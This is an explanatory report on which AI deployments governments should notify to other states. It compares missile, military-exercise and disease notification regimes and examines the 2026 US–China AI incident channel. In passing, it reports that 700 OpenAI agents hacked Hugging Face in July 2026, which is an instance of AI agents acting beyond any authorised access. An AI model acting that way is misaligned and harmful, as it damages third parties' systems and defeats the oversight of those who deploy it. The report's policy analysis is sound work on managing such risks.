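# Which AI deployments should governments notify to other states? Public launches, open-weight releases, internal use and unannounced updates

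## What it means to notify another state of an AI deployment

Notification between states means telling another government about an event that it might otherwise misunderstand or discover by surprise. Governments have long done this for missile launches and large military exercises. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the question of whether they should do the same for deployments, because a company can deploy a powerful new model at any time. Belfield (2025) noted in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that, until recently, governments first heard of such a model from the company's blog post.

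A notifiable event is one that a state must report to another under an agreement. The events considered here are deployments, in which a developer puts a model to real use or changes one that people already use. A deployment may deserve a notice even if nothing has gone wrong, which distinguishes it from an incident. The alert system that the United States and China proposed in September 2026 would cover incidents that threaten national security, as Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*.

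Notification is one of the diplomatic tools called confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of conflict through information or contact without limiting what states may build. (The United Nations uses the term more widely and includes some limits.) *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, traces the term to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to share information about major military activities. Most such measures are voluntary, so states can easily join or drop them, although Puscas reports that states which abruptly abandoned long-standing practices met stern political reactions.

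### Permission, limits and verification

A state that gives notice does not ask for consent. The recipient may object, ask questions or prepare, but the deployment goes ahead on the date the sender has set. In practice the difference between notice and consent can be less clear, as a recent American example suggests. The US government set up a voluntary review of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) before release, and later applied export controls to Anthropic's newest model. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's briefing, asks how voluntary the review is after those controls. A foreign recipient would have no such power over an American company. But the US government would have to learn of a release before it could notify other states, and a government that knows of a release in advance can also stop it. Developers therefore have some reason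 to think a duty to notify could lead to licensing.

Limits restrict what a state may do or build. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such limits. The UN's catalogue, UNODA's *Military confidence building measures*, separates notification from limits, listing advance notice of exercises under communication and caps on their number and size under constraints. But Puscas observes that states have tied many limits to notification requirements, and that a promise to announce an activity already discourages doing it unannounced. The superintelligence proposal sketches a plan that starts with transparency between the United States and China, and Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* would leave release restrictions until confidence-building has restored some trust. A government therefore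 has some reason to suspect that a notification rule is a first step towards restrictions, because some advocates have described it that way.

A notice is the sender's own account, and it does not by itself let the recipient verify what it says. Such accounts have a mixed record. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Puscas, states have submitted few of the agreed forms, and some contents have not matched public information, sometimes only because of haste or poor coordination between agencies. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that outsiders also struggle to confirm what a developer writes about an AI model, and that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or understate its abilities. A release date is easier to trust because the recipient can see whether the release happens on that date.

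### What a notice can achieve

One purpose of notifying another state is to prevent it from misreading the deployment. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) argues that because AI models are general-purpose, a country's having one reveals little about what it intends to do with it. Suppose a company is about to sell a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. A rival government that discovers the model without warning may take it for a state weapon. A notice that names the product, the date and the intended customers offers a more ordinary explanation. It does not prove that explanation, because a state planning an attack could send the same notice.

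Notice also gives governments time to prepare defences. Belfield argues that with early warning, a government could ready its cybersecurity and police responses, prepare schools and other public services, plan retraining for workers, and book evaluators for the date when a model will be ready. Governments that are always catching up, Belfield adds, may overreact and clamp down in the wrong place. This argument is reasoned but untested, and it concerns what companies should tell the public and their own governments before training starts. The part about cyber defence applies best to notifying another state, because network operators everywhere need time to repair the flaws that a new model can find. Other parts apply poorly. Belfield concedes that rivals could move their own launches to beat an announced date, and that details of a computing site might help an attacker.

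The third benefit is regular contact. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the US defence secretary. Officials can easily ignore a line that is used only in a crisis. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, therefore want regular non-emergency exchanges to keep any AI channel working. Deployment notifications would provide these exchanges, since deployments happen far more often than emergencies. Routine exchanges can continue even between hostile states. Russia kept sharing information about missile launches with the United States after invading Ukraine, as Shoker and colleagues note. It is harder to establish whether that made either side safer, but American officials could at least point to it when fears of nuclear escalation were high.

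### The parts of a notification rule

Any rule of this kind has to settle six things.

| Part | What it fixes | What it might be for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The condition that makes an event notifiable | A release date, a measured capability, or a training run above a set number of FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer) |
| Sender | Who gives the notice | The home government, which has legal authority over the developer |
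| Recipient | Who receives it | One rival state, a group of states, or all parties to an agreement |
| Lead time | The time between the notice and the event | Long enough to repair software or to arrange tests |
| Content | What the notice contains | The model's name, the date, the intended users, expected abilities and safeguards |
| Exemptions | What the sender may leave out | Trade secrets, security details, military systems |

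A UN expert group on outer space drew up a similar checklist in 2013, which Puscas reproduces. It covers who, what, why, when and how, and each question applies both to carrying out a measure and to confirming that a state has done so. The second use is easy to forget when drafting, but a rule with a precise trigger is still weak if nobody can tell whether the sender followed it.

It is harder to settle who sends the notice for AI than it was for missiles. The armed forces that launch missiles answer to the government that sends the notice, but private companies build most frontier models. A company would have to notify its home government before that government could notify other states, which would reduce the lead time those states receive. It is also unclear which government office would send the notice. Several US agencies are involved, but according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap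 for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, none is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions, let alone the diplomacy. China has a comparable problem with a different structure.

Belfield gives the fullest list of what a notice would contain, though only for training runs. It includes start and end dates, expected computing power, the kind of data, expected capability, and the computers' location and security. Belfield would share the most sensitive details only with "trusted actors" such as home governments and publish a less detailed version. A rival state is hardly a trusted actor in this sense, so an international notice would probably look more like the public version than the confidential one. Such a notice would be easier to send but would give the recipient less to act on.

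### Why deployment is not one moment

Developers first train a model by using large amounts of data to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output. They then refine it with further training and test it. At this stage they may not know everything it can do, because some abilities appear only in testing. Meanwhile, staff can start using the model for their own work, such as writing code. Selected customers may get it next, then the public. After the launch, the developer keeps changing the model by retraining it, rewriting its standing instructions, adjusting its safety filters or connecting it to new tools, and may eventually put a different model behind the same product name. By then, staff are often already using its successor. A duty to give notice "before deployment" could refer to almost any of these points, and four of them are serious candidates.

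A launch gives outsiders access while the developer keeps the weights. Anyone can use the model after a public launch, while a restricted release limits it to chosen users, either before a public launch or instead of one. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* gives the example of Anthropic and OpenAI, which limited models with strong hacking abilities to selected organisations so that those organisations could repair their software sooner.

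With an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, and anyone can download, run and alter the model. The research group EleutherAI released GPT-J this way. Someone then trained it further on posts from the internet forum 4chan and put the result on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Hugging Face eventually removed that version, as Shoker and colleagues recount, but the removal did not affect any copies people had already saved.

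Internal deployment means that a company uses a model for real work within the company, whether or not outsiders ever get access to it. For example, an engineer might have an unreleased model write code and run experiments for the next one. The Center for American Progress cites a leading developer's statement that models are already helping to develop their successors.

A silent update is a change to a system already in use that the developer does not announce, or announces only afterwards. For example, a chatbot might decline to suggest drug doses on Monday and suggest them freely on Tuesday, under the same name and without an announcement. Judging how large such a change is requires comparing the new version with a baseline version, which is the last version that the sender notified. Silent updates would often go unreported through a channel for incidents. Elmgren and Koh, for instance,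 define an incident as a discrete event that calls for an urgent, large-scale response, and leave out gradual drift in a model's behaviour.

### The 2023 workshop and its successors

In 2023, OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California hosted a workshop that produced an early set of confidence-building measures for this kind of AI. Participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The proceedings, by Shoker and colleagues, propose crisis hotlines, incident sharing, and system cards, which describe a model's intended uses, limitations and adversarial test results. They also recommend marking AI-made content, running joint tests and crisis exercises, and sharing datasets and evaluations. Because private companies develop most of the models, either companies or governments could carry out these measures.

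The workshop participants did not propose any notice of releases or set lead times. The closest thing they discussed was the system card, which could tell a foreign government a good deal about a model without giving it access, but they set no date by which a government should have one. They also saw a weakness in the cards, which often describe the base model, while the public uses a version that the developer has since refined. The participants could not agree on which behaviours or misuses should count as an "incident". A notice of deployment partly avoids this difficulty, because it is easier to tell whether a company has published a model's weights than whether the model's behaviour was dangerous.

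Later proposals have also mostly dealt with incidents rather than deployments. Puscas's 2024 list of possible measures for AI includes an incident database but no notice of releases. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose that the two countries agree on definitions, share information routinely and set procedures for notifying each other of incidents. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, distinguishes formal incident reports from looser, continuing exchanges between developers and government. A deployment notice falls between the two because it is as formal as an incident report but doesn't describe an incident.

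### Four tests for a notifiable event

Whether a deployment suits a notification rule depends on whether outsiders can see it, whether anyone can undo it, whether notice is useful before a particular moment, and who has the information about it.

The less visible a deployment is, the more other states can learn from a notice, and the harder it is for them to detect a missing one. The world sees a public launch within minutes, so a notice can add only lead time, but a failure to send one is obvious at once. With internal use, a notice might be the only way for a foreign government to learn of the deployment, and an omission would be hard to detect from abroad.

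A developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it or restore an earlier version, so even a late notice may lead to a correction. Published weights can't be recalled, so a notice about them is of little use unless it arrives before release, while the home government can still talk to the developer and other states can still strengthen their defences.

Notification is easiest to time when a deployment has a definite date. Internal use may spread from a few researchers to most of a company without a clear start date, and a product that changes every week would generate too many notices for the recipient unless the rule covered only important changes.

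The developer nearly always has the information first. Its home government can pass on only what the law requires the company to disclose or what the company volunteers. Participants in the 2023 workshop had already recognized that officials can hardly give assurances to their foreign counterparts about capabilities they do not know exist within their own borders.

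## Missile launches, military exercises and disease outbreaks: how earlier agreements defined the event

Agreements that require governments to notify each other of missile launches, military exercises or disease outbreaks must define which events count, and they do so differently in each field. A 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union names two types of missile. The Vienna Document, which covers military activities in Europe, sets thresholds for numbers of troops and weapons. The International Health Regulations list a few diseases and have health officials assess the rest by answering four set questions. States have applied these rules for many years, sometimes in bad faith, so anyone drafting a notification trigger for AI deployments can see how well each method has worked.

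### Missile launches

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their missile launch agreement at a summit in Moscow on 31 May 1988, and it took effect the same day. The text published by the U.S. Department of State requires each side to give the other at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. It goes through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments had agreed the year before to set up in Washington and Moscow.

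The negotiators left some room for secrecy. For a launch from a submarine, the sender need only name a sea or a quarter of an ocean, and the sender decides how large an impact area to declare. The negotiators also allowed for delay by making a notice valid for four days from the announced launch date. A government that cancels the launch, or postpones it within those four days, doesn't have to send another message.

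Earlier agreements had covered only some launches. A 1971 agreement applied to missiles that would leave national territory toward the other party. Under a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, governments warned ships and aircraft away from a stretch of ocean but did not have to say that a missile was the reason. The SALT II arms treaty, which the United States never ratified, would have exempted single launches that stayed inside national territory. Officials applying these rules had to know where a missile was going or how many would be launched, whereas since 1988 they have needed to know only the type of missile.

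The agreement was negotiated quickly because most of the drafting was already done. Both sides had put similar notification wording into the draft of START, a much larger treaty on reducing nuclear arms. According to a White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1988), the United States suggested in mid-May taking this wording out of the treaty and agreeing on it separately. The two sides signed the agreement about two weeks later, while START was not signed until 1991.

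The launch notification agreement between the United States and Russia has also lasted, with no reported disruptions since 1988, according to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026). Most information on compliance is confidential, so Alberque and colleagues infer that both sides still comply because neither has accused the other. Russia stopped implementing New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, in February 2023, but says it has kept sending launch notices. In 2024 it notified Washington before firing an Oreshnik missile at Ukraine, even though this was an attack rather than a test. The launch agreement remains in force after New START's expiry in February 2026.

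Broader arrangements did worse. In 2000 the two countries agreed to build a joint centre in Moscow for sharing early-warning data, and to give notice before and after launches of many more kinds of missile and of space rockets. Neither plan went into operation. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements last longer than broad and intrusive ones. The record fits that conclusion, but the 2000 plans also ran into a quarrel over missile defence and disputes about funding, liability and tax, which might have affected a narrower agreement too.

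In 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an attack by American submarine missiles. The bilateral agreement did not cover that launch because it applied only to two types of American and Russian missile. The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement from 2002 with roughly 150 subscribing states, is broader. Its members notify one another of launches and test flights of all ballistic missiles and space launch vehicles, giving the general class of vehicle, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. The notification clause sets no minimum notice period.

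The Code's membership has grown, but notification has not become more consistent. Russia began sending notices under the Code in 2004 and suspended them in 2008, complaining that the United States was not complying. The United States started sending its own in 2010. China, North Korea and Pakistan have never joined. But China notified the United States and other countries before it tested an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in 2024, although no agreement with Washington required it to.

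### Military exercises

A missile launch is a single event with a start time, but armies train every day, and if states had to report all of it, important notices would be hard to pick out from trivial ones. European states therefore agreed to notify each other of exercises above certain sizes. The current rules are in the *Vienna Document 2011* of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Anthony's *Confidence- and security-building measures in Europe* explains that the rules are meant to reduce the risk that neighbours mistake a training mobilisation for the start of an attack.

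A state must give at least 42 days' notice if an exercise reaches any one of the levels in the middle column below. At the higher levels it must also invite other states to send observers.

| Forces taking part | Level for notification | Level for inviting observers |
|---|---|---|
| Troops, including support troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
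| Heavy artillery pieces, mortars and rocket launchers | 250 | 250 |

A separate threshold of 3,000 troops applies to amphibious landings, helicopter landings and parachute assaults, presumably because a small force of that kind can seize ground quickly. The main thresholds have fallen over time. The troop level was 25,000 in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, and states lowered it to 13,000 in 1986. Anthony links the reductions to exercises becoming smaller and less frequent after the Cold War. If states had kept the original number, they would have had fewer and fewer exercises to report, even if they were just as worried about each other.

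#### Exercises called without warning

The 42-day rule exempts exercises that commanders call without telling the troops in advance. These snap exercises test whether units can respond to sudden orders, and six weeks' public notice would spoil the test. If a snap exercise is above the threshold, the state must notify other states when the troops begin. Hillpost quotes a Russian official, Ryzhkov, interpreting the rule the same way after President Putin ordered a surprise drill on the Black Sea. With up to 7,000 personnel, the drill was also too small to require notice, according to Ryzhkov.

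The exemption depends on when the soldiers learn of an exercise, which other states cannot see. A general staff may plan an exercise for months, and it still counts as a snap exercise if the soldiers find out on the day. Russia held six large snap exercises in 2013, including one in February that was the largest of its kind in two decades, and five more in 2014. Russian authorities said that they were testing the results of military reforms. But according to an analysis that Anthony cites, the February 2014 exercise appears to have put forces in position for the operation in Crimea and hidden the movement of special forces and airborne troops there. Russia thus appears to have used a lawful exemption to achieve the kind of surprise that the rule was supposed to prevent.

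#### Disputes about the count

Other disputes have been about whether an exercise reached the threshold. In March 2015 Russia began a snap check of the Northern Fleet, airborne troops and units of its western military district. The Russian state news agency TASS put the total at 38,000 troops and reported that a Russian official, Antonov, said the numbers did not exceed the Vienna Document's levels. Both statements can be true only if most of those troops did not count towards a single land exercise.

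A land exercise is notifiable if it takes place under a single operational command, so a government can avoid notification by holding several exercises at the same time, each with its own commander and name and a total below the limit. Suspicion of Russia's reporting was strong around its Zapad exercise in 2017. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, accused Russia of flouting the Vienna rules. It called Russia's lack of transparency dangerous because, after its use of force in Ukraine, any large exercise might be cover for using force again. The article also gave the notification threshold as 13,000 troops, which is actually the threshold for inviting observers, so even specialists can confuse the two.

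The most serious dispute came in February 2022, when Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania used the Vienna Document to ask Belarus how many troops, tanks and aircraft sorties its joint exercise with Russia would involve. The Russian ambassador to Belarus said on television that the forces were below the notification limit, so there was "nothing to worry about", according to the encyclopedia entry *Vienna Document*. Russia invaded Ukraine two weeks after the Baltic request. *Russian military exercises* (2023), a paper from Hybrid CoE, a European centre that studies hybrid threats, treats the period before the invasion as a Russian failure to apply the document.

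A lower threshold would hardly have stopped a government that had decided to attack. In February 2022 the neighbours needed to know why the troops were there, which they could not have learned from a headcount. Thresholds have been more useful between states that want to reassure each other. Anthony describes compliance with Europe's measures as high for most of their history, and notes that even countries able to watch foreign armies by their own technical means saw value in taking part. States can also disclose more than the rules require. In February 2025 Belarus voluntarily told the other participants about a snap readiness exercise while it was under way, including its aims, timing and number of troops, the state news agency BelTA reported in *Belarus notifies states parties to Vienna Document of Armed Forces combat readiness* (2025).

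### Disease outbreaks

Under the International Health Regulations, officials must use a flow chart, Annex 2, to decide whether to notify the World Health Organization (WHO). A list of diseases or a minimum number of cases would not be enough, because the most dangerous outbreak may involve a previously unknown germ and begin with very few patients. The current version of the flow chart is in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

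The chart begins with four diseases for which a single case is always notifiable: smallpox, polio from the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). Another group, including cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, does not require notice automatically, but officials must assess every event that involves one of them. They must do the same for any other event of possible international concern, even if they don't know the cause. The assessment consists of four questions:

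- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the state must notify WHO. Suppose that doctors in a port city find a dozen patients with a severe pneumonia and cannot identify the cause. Officials must notify WHO even if they don't know whether the disease will spread abroad, because the outbreak is both serious and unusual. The annex also breaks each question into smaller ones with examples. To judge the risk of trade restrictions, for instance, the state can consider whether foreign officials or the international media have already asked for information.

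The state has 24 hours from its own assessment, not from the first case, to send the notice. A slow assessment therefore delays the deadline. A compilation of amendments from WHO (2023) includes proposals from Russia, Malaysia, India, the United States and New Zealand to give states 48 hours to assess an event. The article on notification that states adopted in 2024 has no such limit. A separate annex requires each country to have the capacity to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, which is a weaker duty than a deadline for each event.

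#### How consistently countries apply it

A rule of this kind can fail if its questions pick out the wrong events or if officials apply them inconsistently. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested the questions on 175 past outbreaks and other disease events. An investigator answered them using only what people knew at the time. Three experts, who did not see those answers, then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern.

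The experts chose 46 events, and the investigator would have notified 44 of them. But the investigator would also have notified 80 of the other 129, so only about a third of the notices would have concerned a real international problem. The answers matched the experts' view for 96 percent of events on travel and trade restrictions, 81 percent on international spread, 58 percent on whether the event was unusual, and only 50 percent on whether it was serious.

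Edelstein and colleagues consider this many false alarms acceptable as long as the total number of notices stays low, because a missed epidemic does far more harm than an unnecessary message. False alarms are probably less frequent in practice than in the test, because the investigator applied the criteria rigidly to every event, whereas officials would drop the obvious non-events first. There is less evidence on whether countries agree with one another. An earlier study that they summarise found that national offices were highly consistent with one another, but it checked their decisions against an expert verdict on only nine events.

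*Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of those offices, which the regulations call National Focal Points, with answers from 133 of 193 countries. About 47 percent said they always used Annex 2 to assess a possible emergency, and another 30 percent said they usually did. Most found the 24-hour limit reasonable, but 40 percent needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could send anything. Almost all could get data on a new type of influenza, but only 39 percent could get data on chemical contamination and 29 percent on a radioactive spill. Half wanted numerical thresholds for particular diseases to help them answer the questions in Annex 2.

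Reluctance to report is harder to measure. In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences in carrying out their functions* (2021), only 5 percent of respondents said they had ever decided not to notify a potential emergency. One gave the reason as "maybe fear of its impact". Officials are unlikely to overstate such cases when describing their own compliance. Anema and colleagues found that 31 percent worried about causing needless alarm in a neighbouring government if they contacted its office early, compared with 16 percent for WHO. WHO's duty of confidentiality may partly explain the difference. WHO is generally not allowed to pass a notice on to other states until it has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread or found that control measures are likely to fail.

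WHO can also act on reports from other sources and ask the country concerned to verify them. The country must give an initial reply within 24 hours. If it refuses to cooperate and the risk is serious enough, WHO should share the information it has with other states. WHO's Western Pacific office has run exercises almost every year since 2008 to test whether it can reach the region's focal points. Goddard, Khut and Samaan (2025) found in *Exercise Crystal* that, on average, 99 percent could be reached by e-mail.

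### A listed act, a threshold or a structured judgement

The 1988 agreement lists the acts that require notice. This works if outsiders can see the act and everyone agrees on when it has happened, but the parties have to revise the list when technology changes. The 2005 launch agreement between India and Pakistan, for example, covers ballistic missiles but not cruise missiles, an omission that Alberque and colleagues count among its loopholes. For an AI release, the listed act could be publishing a frontier model's weights, with notice due at least 24 hours before anyone can download them.

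The Vienna Document uses a numerical threshold to determine which military exercises require notification. States must be able to measure the quantity in the same way, and the text has to specify which activities count together, or the notifying state will choose the grouping that suits it. The threshold also needs regular review. European states lowered theirs as armies shrank, while a threshold for a growing technology might have to rise to avoid too many notices. For AI, states could require notification of a release if the developer used more than an agreed number of FLOP to train the model, counting later training toward the total so that nobody could split a large change into small ones.

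Annex 2 requires officials to make a structured judgement about any event outside its short list of diseases. This approach can cover events the drafters did not foresee, but it depends on trained officials who have the information and authority to act within a day. The recipient must also tolerate false alarms and be able to ask questions when no notice arrives. For an AI release, officials could ask whether the model might cause serious harm, whether its abilities are unexpected, whether its effects would cross borders and whether other countries might restrict it. They could notify other states if the answer to at least two of these questions was yes, though almost any model available online would meet the cross-border criterion.

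States can also combine these methods, as the UK government does in its *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*. Once a laboratory confirms a case of a disease that is always notifiable, the British office needs only sign-off from the health department and must notify WHO within 24 hours. For any other event, its staff first consult disease experts about the likely international impact. Because states agreed in advance on which diseases to list, officials can spend their time on events that nobody expected.

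## The US–China channel for AI incidents: what two governments agreed to report in 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks it could become the first US–China mechanism made specifically for AI crises (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). But the published wording is much less detailed than the agreements on missiles, military exercises and diseases. It does not define an incident, name the offices that would exchange messages, set a deadline or mention deployments.

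### From Geneva to the Beijing summit

The two governments had already discussed AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their experts should meet. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive". According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Chinese officials saw the talks as a way to steady the wider relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the National Security Council and the State Department, which led for the United States, saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, say the Geneva meeting stalled, and they want future delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts.

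AI came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 14 May, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol of best practices to stop criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He also said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead, and that this lead was the reason Beijing wanted to talk.

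China gave a broader account five days later. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI. In *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a short report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Guo mentions promoting the technology and improving its governance but not incidents or notification.

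### The proposal of 20 September

US–China relations over AI were tense by the time the Americans proposed an alert system. In July, 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Lim and Kok note that China called the accusation "groundless".

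On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York. The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). He told reporters that the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, but did not explain how the system would work. Greer said that the talks excluded export controls on AI chips, the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. Li described the talks as "not bad", and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

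Officials in New York may also have discussed early warnings of potential threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Such warnings could come before any harm, and might well cover a new model with strong hacking abilities. However, what the two governments published a few days later refers only to incidents.

### The announcements of 25 and 26 September

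The White House issued its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. China's State Council published a matching statement the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant lines of both. In the American text, the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text contains the same commitment but refers to "AI incidents".

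Both texts also announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. China's Commerce Ministry counted the New York meeting as the first, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so this would be the second.

The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but the Chinese statement kept the older term. The difference in terms does not affect the channel, but it shows that each government was publishing its own account. As the summit closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had produced no formal AI agreement. The arrangement between the two armed forces is to be firmer, as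 their governments agreed at the same summit to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote in a post that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

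### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen talks

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the public record comes to mentioning deployments. But officials can explain how they test a model for hacking ability without saying which model they are testing or when its developer will release it.

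The speech also described a channel that would let each country promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Under that wording, the model's home government would send the warning. It is less clear what happens if criminals in one country misuse a model from the other, because the government that first notices the harm would not be the one expected to report it.

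Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That understanding concerns military use of AI and would not require either government to report anything.

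### What the governments have left open

The public statements settle little of what a notification rule needs.

| Part of the rule | What officials have said | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious AI incident | What counts as an incident, and how serious it must be |
| Sender | The country whose model is involved | Which office sends the alert, and how it learns of the incident |
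| Recipient | The other country | Which office receives it and who else may see it |
| Timing | A prompt warning | How many hours or days, and from what moment |
| Content | Nothing specific | Whether the alert names the model, the developer or the cause |
| Exemptions | Nothing specific | Whether military systems and trade secrets stay out |

The July attack on Hugging Face shows how the choice of trigger affects which incidents get reported. Under Bessent's November description, the attack would probably count, because it was serious and involved an American company's models. Under the September proposal, US officials would first have had to decide whether it was a national security event, and they could reasonably have concluded that one company's agents breaking into another company's systems was not. China might have disagreed, since Chinese developers also use the site.

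It is also unclear who would call whom. Finance and trade officials negotiated the channel, but security agencies would probably learn of a cyberattack by an AI agent first. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The Chinese military's refusal to take the 2023 balloon call shows that the problem persists. Sun therefore wants the two countries to designate contact points, classify incidents and agree on emergency procedures. Washington and Moscow use their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers as contact points for missile launches.

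A promise of prompt warning gives the sender even more discretion than WHO's 24-hour rule does. Tracing a cyberattack to a particular model could take weeks. Without an agreed starting point for the duty to warn, a government could wait until it was certain of the cause and still call its warning prompt.

It is unclear whether the channel is operating yet. On 10 November, Bessent still spoke of it as something to set up, and the Shenzhen summit's general pledge of cooperation does not show whether that has happened. The presidents plan to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

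### Notice after harm and notice before release

An incident notice reports that something has gone wrong, while a deployment notice gives another state advance warning of a deployment. Suppose an American company plans a 1 March launch for a model that is very good at finding software flaws. If Beijing received a deployment notice in February, Chinese network operators could spend the remaining weeks repairing their systems. An incident notice would come only after harm had occurred, for example after criminals had used the model to break into hospitals and investigators had worked out how. That would be too late for those hospitals, but it could still help others protect themselves, and the US government could use it to tell Chinese officials that it was not behind the attack.

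The sender also needs different information for each type of notice. The developer has the date and product description needed for a deployment notice, but an incident notice requires the sender to judge how serious the harm is and what caused it, often before all the facts are known.

Incident reports and deployment notices cannot replace each other. A model can cause harm after a year on sale, and a notice sent before its launch would do little to help with the emergency. A developer may also use a powerful new model internally for months without incident, yet a rival government could be alarmed to discover it. An incident channel might not cover Anthropic's sudden withdrawal of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable in June 2026 either, because that resulted from a government's decision rather than a reported accident.

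An early warning of a threat would fall between the two. If testers found before release that a model could disable a common type of power-grid controller, their government could warn others about the controller's flaw without naming the model or giving its release date. The recipients could repair their equipment, though they might still misread the model when they learned of it.

### Why the governments may have chosen incidents

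Political caution is one likely reason the channel covers incidents and not deployments, although this is an inference about the governments' motives. The Straits Times reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. An incident channel doesn't affect companies' release plans, while a duty to notify deployments would raise the question of licensing again. Still, Washington would already know about the models in its voluntary review, so the harder decision would be whether to tell China about them.

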